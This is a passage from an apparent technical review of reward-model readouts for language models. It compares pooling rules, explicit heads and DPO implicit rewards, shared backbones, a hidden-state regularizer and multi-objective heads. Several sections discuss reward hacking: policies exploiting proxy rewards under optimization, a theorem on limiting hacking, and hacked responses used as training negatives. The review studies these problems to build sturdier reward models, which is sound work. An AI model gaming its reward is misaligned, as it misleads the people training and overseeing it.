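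The paper attributes this below-random result to the last token failing to capture how the query relates to the whole candidate. But headlines are short, so the start of a candidate is never far from its last token. A result below random also suggests that something went wrong in training, since a readout that only missed information should select about as well as chance. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the result reflects a weakness of last-token pooling or one bad run.

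### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Whether the backbone was frozen explains part of the pattern. The last token clearly beat a full average in the two studies that compared them on a frozen backbone (Xie and colleagues; Deng and colleagues). With trained backbones, the last token won on LLaMA-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, lost on Qwen3-4B and in the headline test, and roughly tied on Qwen3-8B and Molmo2-4B. This would fit if next-token pretraining leaves the most useful summary at the end of the input and preference training can then make other positions informative too.

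None of these studies compared last-token pooling with a full average on the same backbone both frozen and trained, so the evidence for this explanation remains indirect. In the closest comparison, by Sharma and colleagues, pooling the last 50 tokens added three points with a frozen backbone and three or four with a trained one. This gives no sign that training changes the value of pooling, but a 50-token window is much closer to last-token pooling than a full average is.

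Including the prompt in the mean could matter more than it first appears. Suppose a linear head reads the mean of m prompt tokens and n response tokens, with average token scores p and q. The reward is

r = (m·p + n·q)/(m + n).

Causal attention makes the prompt's mean token score, p, identical for two responses to the same prompt, but p cancels from the comparison only if the responses have the same length. With 300 prompt tokens, p = 0 and a mean response token score of q = 1, a 100-token response scores 0.25 and an equally good 300-token response scores 0.50. If p is 2 instead, they score 1.75 and 1.50, and the shorter one ranks higher. The prompt's token scores therefore act as a bonus or penalty for length, which training can set differently for each prompt.

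The baselines from Miao and colleagues have a hidden layer in the head, so this formula doesn't hold exactly for them. Their pooled vector still includes the prompt's average state, weighted by m/(m + n), and this weight carries information about response length. Their mean pooling scored 34.8% on Hard when it excluded the prompt and 41.4% when it included it, but the version that excluded the prompt also had refinement blocks. Running the same model with and without prompt tokens in the mean would isolate the effect of including them.

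Task type explains less. On safety alone, mean pooling won on both Qwen models, while the last token won on Phi-3.5-mini, on Qwen3-4B with refinement, and in the selection experiment on Llama 2. Differences between the safety tests can't fully explain this, because the result also reverses within RM-Bench. RM-Bench tests the ranking of prepared responses and includes harmless requests that a model should answer, while Deng and colleagues measured only how often the selected response was unsafe.

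Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly as many as Qwen3-4B, yet different rules worked best for the two models. Miao and colleagues attribute the Phi results to the limited capacity of compact models, but that limit should affect both models about equally. A difference in pretraining seems more likely and would also fit the poor result for LLaMA's end token, but nobody has tested this explanation by changing the pretraining.

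Chance could explain many of the smaller gaps. Miao et al., Yang et al. and Sharma et al. each report one accuracy per readout, with no spread across repeated training runs. Yang et al.'s average moved by one point when they changed only the loss, so the 0.2-point gap between their pooling rules could disappear or reverse in another run, and the 1.8-point gap on Qwen3-4B probably could too. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 0.073 gap in macro-F1 between Xie et al.'s probes, because training a linear probe on fixed features is far more stable than training a language model.

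Miao and colleagues propose that the location of the evidence is the cause, but these experiments barely test this. None of the ablations covered here shuffles the sentences of a response, moves the same error from the beginning to the end, or controls length separately for each pooling rule. RM-Bench's Hard split is the nearest substitute, but it changes length and Markdown formatting together. The benchmark's code problems would help separate the two, because their right and wrong answers are much closer in length than those in chat. However, Miao and colleagues report accuracy by domain and by difficulty, but not Hard accuracy within each domain.

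## Experiments comparing a score head with a score read from word probabilities

The pooling comparisons all used a reward head. An implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words in the response. Replacing the head with an implicit reward can raise or lower accuracy by more than ten points, depending on the test.

### Two scores from one language model

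With the default readout, the explicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is w·h(x, y) + b, where h(x, y) is the final hidden state. The implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Here π is the language model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant that sets the scale. Both kinds of model can start from the same pretrained network and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss, which is called DPO when applied to the implicit reward. Any difference in accuracy between two models matched in this way must come from the readout.

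The implicit form doesn't limit which rankings a flexible enough model can express. For any scoring function R, the model that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(R(x, y)/β) has an implicit reward equal to R minus a constant. The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Differences between the two readouts therefore come from inductive bias.

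### The implicit reward is a sum over tokens

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm turns the implicit reward into a sum:

r(x, y) = β Σₜ log[π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)/π₀(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

Suppose β is 0.1 and the average log-ratio per token is 0.05. A 20-token response then scores 0.1 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.1, and a 200-token response scores 1.0. The Bradley–Terry model would predict that people prefer the longer one 71% of the time, although the two score the same per token. If the average is −0.05 instead, the scores are −0.1 and −1.0, and the shorter response scores higher. Summing over tokens makes scores larger in magnitude for longer responses, so it favors them only when the average log-ratio is positive.

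DPO's implicit reward is often higher for the longer response. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used implicit rewards to choose preferred and rejected responses for further training, and the preferred ones were on average 1,031 characters longer. Adding a length penalty to the reward changed the average difference to −21 characters. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained DPO models on dialogue data where preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained models produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that the implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on data like its training set, but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. A benchmark of fixed responses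 can therefore miss much of the length bias.

In mathematics, length can distort a summed score for another reason. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LaSeR* that wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones, which makes the implicit reward an unreliable guide to correctness.

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives both responses in the example a score of 0.005. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses this version of DPO with β = 5. For a 50-token response, each token's log-ratio has a weight of 5/50 = 0.1, as in ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. For a 500-token response, the weight is 0.01. Normalizing therefore dilutes each token's contribution in a long response, as mean pooling does.

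Dividing by response length, which the *Limite 1B* report describes as removing the length bias, removes only the automatic growth with length. The token ratios can still favor long responses, for example if training raises the probability of phrases that open another paragraph. *SimPO* (2024), which uses the average log-probability as the reward and drops π₀, still found the division crucial, because models trained without it tended to write longer but worse text. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) instead sums over the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each response.

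### How one training step affects a paraphrase

The readouts differ in more than length. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how a training step on one pair of responses changes the score of a response outside the pair. Their analysis holds the backbone fixed, so training changes only the head in the explicit model and only the unembedding matrix in the implicit model. The unembedding matrix turns hidden states into word probabilities and has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

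For the explicit model, the new response's score changes by

η · g · (h·h₊ − h·h₋),

where h, h₊ and h₋ are the final hidden states of the new, chosen and rejected responses, η is the learning rate, and g is one minus the probability that the model gave to the human choice. If the new response paraphrases the chosen one, h·h₊ might be 0.9 and h·h₋ 0.2, and its score rises by 0.7ηg. The words of the paraphrase matter only through its hidden state, and pretraining tends to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings.

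The implicit model behaves differently even with one-word responses. Suppose the chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected answer is "no". Both words follow the same prompt, so the softmax denominators cancel when the loss compares them, and the training step changes only the rows for "yes" and "no". The words "certainly" and "nope" start with equal rewards because π and π₀ are initially identical, and since their rows never change, they stay tied however long training continues. The implicit reward for "certainly" depends on that word's own row and the hidden state before the word, whereas the explicit head reads a hidden state computed after the backbone has processed the word.

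In longer responses, a paraphrase can even move the wrong way. The change in its implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the paraphrase and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens by a coefficient ρ. When the tokens differ,

ρ = −p − q + s,

where p and q are the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and s is the dot product of the two contexts' next-token distributions. If both contexts give "yes" 50%, "certainly" 30% and many other words tiny shares, then s ≈ 0.34 and ρ ≈ −0.46. Making "yes" more likely makes "certainly" less likely, because the two compete for the same probability. Making "no" less likely similarly frees probability for "nope". With one-word answers these effects cancel in the comparison, because the chosen and rejected words share a context, but they need not cancel when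 the responses begin differently.

Razin and colleagues turn the one-word case into a theorem with three assumptions:

- Hidden states stay fixed during training.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Some setting of the head, and some setting of the unembedding matrix, ranks all the training pairs correctly.

The theorem also assumes gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and a test set of single tokens that never appear as training responses. Both models then fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit model's test accuracy stays at 50% throughout training. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the test pairs that the max-margin direction ranks correctly, where the max-margin direction is the one that separates the training pairs by the widest margin. If the hidden states don't place "certainly" nearer to "yes" than to "no", the theorem doesn't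 guarantee that the explicit model will generalize either.

### Paraphrases in a controlled test

Razin and colleagues tested whether the effect still occurs when the whole network trains, using prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected responses that disagree, such as "Considering the statement, I say no". They then tested reworded versions, including "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The experiment used four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds.

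Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On the rewordings, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%. If the implicit models had only failed to generalize, they would have scored near chance. Competition between similar words explains why they scored far below it. But the test made memorizing words unusually easy, since the training data contained only eight distinct responses.

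### Chat, translation, mathematics and code

In a larger experiment, the same team used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and again three seeds. They trained each model on 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, and separately on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and to translate them into French and Spanish. Each test had 200 pairs. The table shows accuracy averaged over models and seeds.

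| Test | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit / implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit / implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% / 64.6% | 48.7% / 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% / 57.9% | 46.7% / 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% / 61.6% | 48.4% / 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% / 61.2% | 48.5% / 46.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% / 73.7% | 98.8% / 51.5% |
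| RewardMATH | 59.4% / 59.3% | 97.1% / 97.2% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% / 83.0% | 60.4% / 74.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the original test responses and all 18 on the paraphrases. Both kinds of model had fitted more than 99% of their training pairs, so undertraining doesn't explain why the implicit models lost.

The chat results are weaker evidence than they seem that rewording hurts implicit models more than explicit ones. The implicit models were less accurate on every version, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy about equally for both, by 6.7 points for the implicit models and 6.5 for the explicit ones. Translation lowered the implicit models' accuracy less, by 3.0 points in French compared with 10.7. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test set already works like a change of wording, because its responses resemble the training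 responses in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but it means the paraphrase test alone can't distinguish their explanation from a general weakness on chat.

The models trained on RewardMATH give clearer support. Explicit and implicit models both scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. Implicit models trained on chat did better on the same RewardBench pairs, scoring 73.7%. The implicit models trained on RewardMATH had apparently learned something specific to that dataset's text.

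Implicit models did better than explicit ones when tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on. After training on chat, they led by 22.4 points on RewardBench mathematics, where the explicit models were near chance, and by 7.6 on code. After training on mathematics, they led by 13.6 points on code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work. The implicit models' summed scores may help them when right and wrong answers differ consistently in length, which a test with length-matched pairs could check.

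They tested two other explanations for the deficit on chat, using Llama 3.1 8B. The first was that hidden states in the middle of the response might distort the implicit reward, which depends on hidden states throughout the response. But an explicit model that averaged all the response's hidden states behaved much like the ordinary last-token version. The second was that π₀ causes the gap, but the gap remained when they dropped π₀ from the implicit reward. The pattern also held when they changed the learning rate and β.

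In an earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both types from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On held-out data from the training source, explicit models beat implicit ones in 52% of comparisons, about what chance would give. On data from other sources, explicit models won more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The two types had different learning rates and numbers of training passes, so this comparison isolates the effect of the readout less cleanly. Its results on unfamiliar data also conflict with the implicit models' lead in mathematics and code, which suggests that the kind of shift matters more than its size.

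Lin and colleagues also used each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Released models show a gap in the same direction. On the pairwise test in *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, a DPO-trained model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 55.4%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model on a Llama backbone of the same size, scored 68.0%. The two models' training data also differ, so the readout may account for only part of the gap.

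### Ranking answers without being able to write them

An alternative explanation for why implicit models do worse is that their task is harder. The same network both scores and writes responses, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognizing one. If an implicit model had to learn both, it would have more to learn from the same data.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained both types on 1,000 graphs, mostly with 10 vertices, each paired with a valid and an invalid route. On new graphs, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%. When asked to write a route for each training and test graph, the implicit model produced no valid routes.

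The reward formula allows this because it measures a change in probability, not the probability itself. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while multiplying the total probability of correct responses by at most exp(δ/β). With δ and β both 0.01, that factor is about 2.7. A random ordering of 10 vertices has a 1 in 181,440 chance of tracing a given cycle, and multiplying that chance by 2.7 raises it to only about 1 in 67,000.

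The experiment therefore rules out the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good answers before it can rank them. The difficulty of generating answers may still affect how well DPO trains a policy, since a model that ranks routes perfectly but never writes a valid one is useless as a policy.

### The probability of "Yes"

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) appends the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a prompt and response, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, rather than the probabilities of the response's own words. Training raises the probability of "Yes" after correct answers and of "No" after incorrect ones.

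Despite its form, this readout is close to a linear head with last-token pooling. If h is the hidden state at the end of the question, the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are

log[P(Yes)/P(No)] = (U_Yes − U_No)·h,

where U_Yes and U_No are the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. The difference between the rows acts as the head's weight vector. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) had already built a reward head this way, by scaling and shifting the output for one reserved token. The main practical difference is that the head starts from rows with a pretrained meaning, and that the question gives the backbone a reason to collect its judgment at the end.

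If implicit models do worse because they depend on the response's particular words, a "Yes" score should avoid the problem. In the controlled test of agreement and disagreement, it ranked every rewording correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.4% on the original test, between the other two readouts, and 66% to 67% on the paraphrases and translations, about the same as the linear head. Like the linear head, it did poorly on RewardBench mathematics, scoring 49.7%. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8% there, compared with 51.5% for the implicit model.

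The "Yes" model used its own loss rather than the Bradley–Terry loss, so these comparisons change the loss as well as the readout. Still, it resembled the explicit model in its strengths and weaknesses. This favors Razin and colleagues' explanation over the idea that reading scores from a vocabulary is a problem in general.

Yang, Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to a policy that judges its own mathematical solutions. To score a solution of any length, they take the log-probability of one unused vocabulary token immediately after the solution, subtract a constant, and multiply the result by 0.1. Training raises this log-probability from about −23 toward −13 for correct solutions, but the token is still too unlikely to affect what the policy writes.

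With Qwen2.5-7B, this score distinguished the policy's correct solutions from its wrong ones with an average F1 of 79.6% on five mathematics benchmarks. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 77.4% on the same solutions, and one with 72 billion parameters reached 80.0%. The self-scoring model had trained on its own solutions, which probably gave it an advantage. On general reasoning questions, its F1 during training was only 65% to 70%, which the team attributes partly to labels from a weaker checker.

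### Changing what the log-ratio learns

An implicit reward also scores every partial response, because the sum can stop at any token. Ordinary training barely constrains these partial scores. If a two-step solution should have a total reward of 1, the loss is the same whether the steps score 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that the problem is this mismatch rather than the log-ratio itself. They divide the running sum by the number of tokens so far and train it at every token to predict whether the final answer will be correct. On Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the average F1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions, from 27.8% with a DPO reward to 39.1%. Accuracy at choosing the best of several complete solutions rose less, from 25.1% to 28.1%. The larger gain came on partial solutions, where the old training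 had left the score undetermined, so part of the weakness of implicit rewards there comes from the training target rather than the readout.

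## Experiments on sharing a backbone between models, heads and ensemble members

A reward model can have its own backbone or share one. The term "shared backbone" can mean any of four arrangements, which differ in what is shared.

| Arrangement | Shared part | Reason for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and policy | One set of weights, trained on both tasks | Less computation, and a reward model that might keep up with the policy |
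| Reward head and language-modeling head | One set of weights inside the reward model | Hidden states that stay useful for text |
| Heads for several objectives | One set of weights inside the reward model | Labels for one objective may help with another |
| Members of an ensemble | Usually only the pretrained starting point | Pretraining is expensive |

Ensemble members normally have separate weights by the end of training, but they can still make the same errors because they started from the same pretrained model.

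### One network for the reward model and the policy

Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model and policy from the same GPT-2 model but trained them as separate networks. They had hoped to use one network with two heads, which would have needed one forward pass instead of two. Training the policy might then also have improved the reward model and made it harder to exploit.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports several failed attempts to share weights between the reward model and the policy. The paper attributes the failures to data imbalance, since the reward model had at most 60,000 labeled samples and the policy had 2 million episodes. If the network sees each labeled sample only once, policy training dominates the shared weights. If it sees the samples often enough to offset this, it overfits to them.

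Their separate reward model made a single pass over the labels to avoid overfitting. When they collected new comparisons during training, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model with a new randomly initialized head. A network shared with the policy can't be restarted this way without discarding the policy.

The team gives no measurements from the failed runs, so this is a report of a practical difficulty, not a controlled comparison. A large enough network could represent both functions, so the difficulty isn't a representational limit. If the diagnosis is right, the difficulty should shrink when labels are as plentiful as episodes.

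Stiennon and colleagues tested a different kind of sharing, between the policy and a value function. Both teams trained their policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a value function to predict the final reward from a partial response, then reinforces choices that turned out better than predicted. A value function learns from the reward model's scores rather than from human comparisons, and changes along with the policy. A bad value function makes training less efficient, but it doesn't change which responses score highly.

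Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues compared this with two separate networks, which reached a clearly higher reward. They explain that in a shared network, early updates to the value function can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining. Separate networks use more memory, but they also let the team start the value function from the reward model's weights, which may account for some of the benefit. The comparison measured the learned reward, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the resulting summaries.

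### A policy and a judge with shared weights

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, did train a policy and a scoring model in one network. Their task is to translate planning problems from English into PDDL, a formal language, so that a program called a solver can search for a plan. A single Qwen2.5-7B model plays three roles:

- The Actor writes the translation.
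- The Judge reads the problem and the translation, and predicts through a scalar head whether the solver will succeed.
- The Editor repairs a failed translation in up to five steps, using the solver's error messages.

The roles share about 95% of the weights, and each role has about 1.67% of its own. The Actor's reward is 0.3 times the Judge's score, plus 1 if the solver succeeds on its first translation.

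The Judge is in effect a reward model trained on labels from the solver instead of human comparisons. The solver checks every translation the Actor writes, so the Judge gets one label per episode, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had one for every 33 episodes. The design's success is therefore consistent with their diagnosis, although the task, the model and much else also differed.

A translation can be solvable without being faithful to the original problem. If the problem asks for a tower of four blocks and the Actor writes a goal with two, the solver will solve the easier problem. On four domains from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, the full system's translations were solvable 70.8% of the time and both solvable and faithful 66.3% of the time, so about 6.4% of the solvable translations were unfaithful. That share was 33.3% without the Judge and 35.7% with reinforcement learning on solver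 success alone. The Judge thus seems to help considerably, even though it trained only on solver results. But neither comparison keeps the Judge and gives it separate weights, so they don't show whether sharing weights matters.

### The theorem on shared backbones and reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem that a shared backbone limits reward hacking, meaning gains in the Actor's reward that don't come from more correct translations. They subtract a multiple of the gradient of correctness from the gradient of the Actor's reward, both with respect to the weights. If the result is g, a small weight change Δθ produces a hacking gain of g·Δθ.

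For a change of length 1, the largest possible gain is the length of the part of g that lies in the directions in which the weights may move. If g is random, with variance σ² in every direction, that length is about σ√d for d allowed directions. The theorem then counts directions:

- With three separate models, the Actor can change all of its P weights without affecting the Judge or Editor, so the gain grows like σ√P.
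- With a shared backbone, the theorem counts only changes that leave the Judge and Editor as they were. It places these in the Actor's private head, which has h weights, so the gain is at most on the order of σ√h.

If the private head holds 1.67% of the weights, the bound falls by a factor of √(1/0.0167), or about 7.7. So even if its assumptions hold, the theorem predicts that hacking will decrease but not disappear.

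The number of weights matters only because the theorem spreads g evenly over all of them, and real gradients need not be spread this way. Sharing the backbone would not reduce the gain if g lay entirely in the Actor's private head, but the theorem's constraint would reduce the gain to zero if g lay entirely in the backbone.

Most of the result depends on the assumption that any change to the backbone disturbs the Judge or the Editor. For small changes, holding one number in their output fixed rules out at most one direction of change in the backbone's weights. Holding 10 million numbers fixed would rule out at most 10 million of roughly 6.6 billion directions, or 0.15%, leaving the Actor's training free to change the backbone in nearly every direction. No training set of realistic size can make the Judge and Editor sensitive to every direction in a network this large.

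Training doesn't enforce the constraint either, because it minimizes a weighted sum of the three roles' losses. A change that harms the Judge can still lower that sum if the Actor improves enough. A more generous Judge would even raise the Actor's reward. The solver's verdicts correct the Judge when it overrates unsolvable translations, but not when it overrates translations that are solvable but unfaithful. Sharing could also make the Judge miss the same errors as the Actor, because if the backbone fails to register that a constraint is missing, both roles may overlook it.

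The experiment that might support the theorem has a different problem, because training seems to have failed for the separate models. On Mystery BlocksWorld, a domain with disguised names for objects and actions, the shared system scored 71.0% and three separate 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.0%. The score is the share of attempts in which the solver found a plan, so an Actor that had learned to hack the solver would score high and drift a lot. A score of zero means that the Actor produced nothing solvable. Without any training on planning, the same Qwen model reached 32% on this domain when the team prompted it to write PDDL and allowed up to six solver calls.

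The ablation also conflicts with the paper's faithfulness results. In the ablation, the system with the Actor and Editor but no Judge has 0.0% solver success on Mystery BlocksWorld. In the faithfulness results, the system without the Judge has 13% faithful success on the same domain, and a translation has to be solvable to count as faithful. One of these numbers must be wrong unless the two versions differ in some other way. A better test of the theorem would train shared and separate models until they solved about the same share of problems, then compare how often their translations drift.

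### Keeping the language-modeling head

A reward model can also share its backbone with a text-generation task that doesn't involve the policy. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) did this to protect what the backbone learned in pretraining. An ordinary reward model starts with a random head, so the first updates move the backbone in an arbitrary direction and can distort useful features.

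Their generalizable reward model (GRM) keeps the language model's original output layer next to the reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimizes

loss = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text.

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss. In the default version, L_text rewards the language-modeling head for giving the chosen response a high probability:

L_text = −log σ(β log π(y_chosen|x)).

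The team set α to 0.01 and β to 0.1. For a long response, log π is a large negative number, so L_text is almost exactly β times the ordinary language-modeling loss. The text loss therefore has an effective weight of only about 0.001. The team got similar results when they used the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.001.

The team derives the text loss from a game between the reward model and an adversarial policy. The reward function completely determines that policy in the derivation, but the actual model's language-modeling head has its own weights, so its policy can differ from the one the reward function determines. The derivation therefore only motivates the method, and the case for using the method depends on the experiments.

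Yang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2B on subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of pairwise comparisons. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar datasets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments of answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Training pairs and model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
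|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000, frozen backbone | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000, ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000, GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000, frozen backbone | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000, ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000, ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000, GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000, frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000, ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
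| 400,000, ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000, GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone instead of freezing it lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 3.7 points, which fits the idea that training distorts pretrained features. It made no difference on MT-Bench. With more data, the model with the trained backbone overtook the frozen one on both sets.

The GRM was more accurate than the ordinary model in all nine comparisons, by 6.4 to 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.1 to 3.9 points on the other two tests. The size of the benefit on unfamiliar data therefore depends a lot on the dataset.

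The text loss could help by preserving pretrained features or because the chosen responses are useful extra training material. The team tested this by computing the text loss on ordinary pretraining text instead. With 400,000 preference pairs, this worked about as well, scoring 79.2% on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5%, about halfway between the ordinary model and the GRM. Preserving features therefore seems to explain most of the benefit when data is plentiful, while the chosen responses also seem to help when data is scarce.

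The default GRM has a hidden layer in its reward head and the ordinary model doesn't, so the models compared in the table differ in two ways. The team also tested a GRM with a linear head on RewardBench. With Mistral 7B as the base model and 400,000 training pairs, it averaged 79.5% and the ordinary model averaged 76.3%, so the hidden layer isn't necessary for the gain.

With 40,000 pairs, the averages were 78.3% and 68.2%, but most of that gap comes from the reasoning section, where the scores were 82.5% and 57.9%. Scores in this section are very unstable. Label smoothing, a small change to the loss that discourages overconfidence, scored 79.7% there without any text loss, while adding a margin to the loss scored 43.6%. The gap in averages is therefore weak evidence about hidden states.

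### Regularized hidden states under optimization

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the GRM is harder to exploit. They took a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality, and used it to label 20,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models on those labels and optimized responses against the proxies.

In best-of-N sampling with N up to 405, the gold score of the responses chosen by the Mistral-based GRM rose by about 1.5. With the ordinary Mistral-based model, the gold score dropped toward the end while the proxy score kept rising, and it finished only about 0.5 above its starting point. With PPO, the gold score began to fall early in training under the ordinary models but rose with the proxy score under the GRM. This was a harsh test because the PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When the team flipped 25% of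 the training labels, the GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterward.

The gold model was also built on Mistral 7B, so a text loss that keeps a Mistral proxy close to its pretrained features might make its scores match the gold model's more closely without making them a better measure of quality. This can't fully explain the GRM's advantage, because the GRM also did better with Gemma proxies, though by less. GPT-4o provided a more independent check on 100 prompts. With Gemma-based reward models, it chose the GRM-trained policy's response 68% of the time and the ordinary policy's 27%. With Mistral-based reward models, the figures were 73% and 21%.

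### Several objectives on one backbone

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang et al., 2026) compared ways to score helpfulness and harmlessness with one backbone, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o rated each response from −2 to 2 on both qualities and weighted them according to the query. A harmless question gets weights of (1, 0), so only helpfulness counts, and a request for something dangerous gets (0, 1). After some adjustment of the weights, the policy trains on the weighted sum.

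They tested three designs:

- A single head predicts the weighted score.
- In the sequential design, two heads first learn helpfulness and harmlessness. The team then freezes these heads and trains a small network to turn their two outputs into the weighted score.
- In the parallel design, heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score all read the backbone and train together.

The table shows pairwise accuracy on pairs whose labeled scores differ by at least 2. The last column covers only pairs with a difference of at least 4.

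| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score | Weighted score, gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | – | – | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% |

The sequential design limits what the reward can represent. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and response B scores −1 and 1. If the query is harmless, helpfulness should decide, and A should win by 2 to −1. If the query is dangerous, harmlessness should decide, and B should win by 1 to −2. As long as the two heads score accurately, the small network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to rank the responses the same way whatever its weights are. In the parallel design, the head for the weighted score reads a hidden state that can also depend on the query.

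The single head has no such limit. The parallel model's weighted score also comes from one head on the same backbone, so a single-head model could in principle produce exactly the same scores. The single-head model's 17-point deficit must therefore come from training. Weighted scores run from −2 to 2, so a gap of 4 means one response has the best possible score and the other the worst. A model that gets almost a fifth of these pairs wrong has probably trained badly, and better tuning might remove much of the deficit.

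The parallel model also learns from more labels. With equal weights, a response that scores 0 on both qualities has the same weighted score, 0, as one that is very helpful and very harmful. The single head is trained only on that weighted score, while the parallel model is trained on the separate ratings. The experiment therefore supports using labels for each quality when they are available, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding heads.

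To make their reward model harder to exploit, Wen and colleagues also replaced 10% of the rejected responses in their comparison data with formulaic responses that a single-objective model had produced by reward hacking. Some of the reward model's robustness may come from these examples.

They support the parallel design with a theorem that it has strictly lower error than either alternative. The proof adds up each head's Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. Adding is valid when the labels' errors are independent. For example, if two labels measure the same quantity with independent errors of variance 1, their average has an error variance of 1/2, but if the second label copies the first, the variance stays at 1. In this dataset, the weighted label is calculated from the helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so its errors overlap with theirs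 and the information doesn't simply add.

Two other steps in the proof fail to show that the parallel design is always better. The proof requires the extra labels to provide information about every direction in parameter space, but two extra labels for each of the dataset's roughly 123,000 items can cover at most 246,000 directions, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter backbone has. The proof also moves from squared error to ranking error through an upper bound, and lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a lower ranking error. The theorem still gives a reason to expect extra labels to help.

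### Ensembles that start from one pretrained model

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. It protects against exploitation only if the members make different errors, so that when one overrates a response, the others don't. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much a common starting point weakens this protection.

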